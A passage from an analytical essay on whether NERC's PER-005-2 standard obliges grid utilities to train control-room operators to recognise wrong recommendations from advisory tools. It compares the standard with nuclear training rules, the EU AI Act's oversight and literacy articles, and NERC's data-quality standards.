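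The NRC combines a binding method with non-binding commentary on what the method should produce. Under the commentary, learning objectives should come from sources such as the task analysis, unfamiliar features of the interface, and wrong diagnoses that operators make in trials. On that approach, a good analysis will find failure modes even though the rule doesn't list them. NERC's arrangement is similar, with R1 as the method and its guidelines and 2024 white paper as much less detailed commentary.

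The nuclear definition can't be read into PER-005-2, because NERC avoided prescribing any one model and FERC refused to make the Department of Energy's handbook mandatory. The nuclear regulator can also review a new plant's training program alongside a known control-room design, while NERC wrote one standard for many different control rooms.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a better example for the utility, because it is binding and deals directly with the ways people can misjudge an AI system. Three of its articles matter here:

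- **Article 4** requires companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy.
- **Article 14** requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and disregard or override that output.
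- **Article 26** requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Together, Articles 14 and 26 come close to an explicit duty to teach operators about tool errors. A European grid company could hardly say that an operator had the necessary training to oversee a high-risk advisory tool if the operator had never learned that the tool could be wrong. But the Act contains no syllabus and doesn't require a simulator exercise or even a written example of a wrong recommendation. Article 14 mainly requires the supplier to build a system that people can oversee.

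The Act's high-risk category includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. It is debatable whether that covers a congestion advisory. A company could argue that the advisory only makes suggestions and that separate protection systems keep the grid safe. The case for including it is stronger if operators depend on its figures and a mistake could endanger people or property.

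The literacy duty has applied since February 2, 2025. The Act's high-risk duties in electricity supply were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. It also proposed ending the companies' literacy duty and instead requiring governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy.

The Act is limited as evidence about PER-005-2. European legislators named AI's failings because they were writing a law about AI. NERC's drafters were revising a general training standard in 2013, before today's advisories existed, and had no particular reason to mention machine learning. They did know about state estimators and alarm software, so their omission of those older tools is stronger evidence, but they didn't name any other equipment in R1 either.

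### NERC's standards on tool quality

NERC's binding rules about bad data and faulty analysis in control rooms are outside its training standards. TOP-010-1(i) applies to transmission operators and balancing authorities, and IRO-018-1(i) to reliability coordinators. Transmission operators and reliability coordinators must have a procedure for judging the quality of their real-time data and of the analysis in their real-time assessments. The procedure must include actions for dealing with problems and a way to show operators how good the data and analysis are. Balancing authorities have a similar duty for their data. All three must also have a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm processor has failed, a warning FirstEnergy's operators did not get in August 2003.

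These duties fall on the utility, not the individual operator, and neither standard requires training. A utility could therefore argue that NERC has already dealt with tool errors and chose procedures and warnings as the remedy. That policy is reasonable, since an on-screen warning is more dependable than an operator's suspicion that a tool is wrong.

However, a warning helps only if the operator knows what to do about it. If the screen shows that the analysis behind a real-time assessment is poor, someone has to decide whether to keep using it, call an engineer or switch to another method. If the utility's procedure gives that job to the operator, it seems to belong on the task list, and R1 would then require training for it. In this way, the tool-quality standards can bring some training on tool errors into PER-005-2.

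However, these standards may not cover the hypothetical overload. NERC defines a real-time assessment as an evaluation of existing and potential operating conditions. The assessment would show that the line was over its limit, and the advisory would then recommend a remedy. If the utility treats the advisory as separate from the assessment, the standards don't clearly require it to warn operators that a recommendation rests on old outage data. Operators might see a reassuring quality indicator for the assessment and assume that it covers the advisory too.

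### Silence in a rule about method

The texts differ in both what they name and how far they bind:

| Text | What it includes about failures | Force |
|---|---|---|
| PER-005-2, R1 | Nothing | Binding |
| PER-006-1 | Protection systems, but not specifically how they fail | Binding on generator operators |
| 10 CFR 55.4 | Nothing | Binding on nuclear plants |
| NUREG-0711 | Failure modes, symptoms and backups | Guidance |
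| EU AI Act | Limits, anomalies and over-reliance | Binding in the EU, mostly for high-risk systems |
| TOP-010-1(i) and IRO-018-1(i) | Warnings about poor data, poor analysis and failed alarms | Binding, but not about training |

When a rule lists subjects, leaving one out suggests that it isn't required. PER-006-1 names two kinds of equipment, so a plant can safely conclude that it doesn't require a course on fuel handling. R1 lists no subjects, so the absence of tool failures doesn't show that training can skip them. R1 doesn't mention voltage, frequency or line flows either, and no utility would conclude that its operators needn't learn about those.

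NERC's abandoned task list had one entry on confirming the accuracy of reliability assessment tools and another on managing line loading by redispatching generators. R1 contains neither. If the omission freed utilities from teaching the first, it also freed them from teaching the second, which would leave operators without training in one of their basic jobs. The absence of tool errors from R1 is therefore very weak evidence that utilities may ignore them. It also isn't evidence that utilities must teach them, so the argument for that has to rest on the method and on how operators do their work.

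The utility's remaining argument is that, in fairness, a company that could face a High violation should be able to tell in advance what it must teach. NERC itself criticised PRC-001 for leaving companies unsure. The best answer is that R1 requires the utility to work out what its operators need, and that analysis determines what it must teach. Alder, the invented utility that wrote down the need to recognise wrong recommendations but never taught it, can't plausibly claim to be surprised. Cedar has a better claim, because it did its analysis before it had the advisory, and nothing in the standard's text would have prompted it to look at the advisory in particular. That claim would be much harder to make after the first wrong recommendation came to light.
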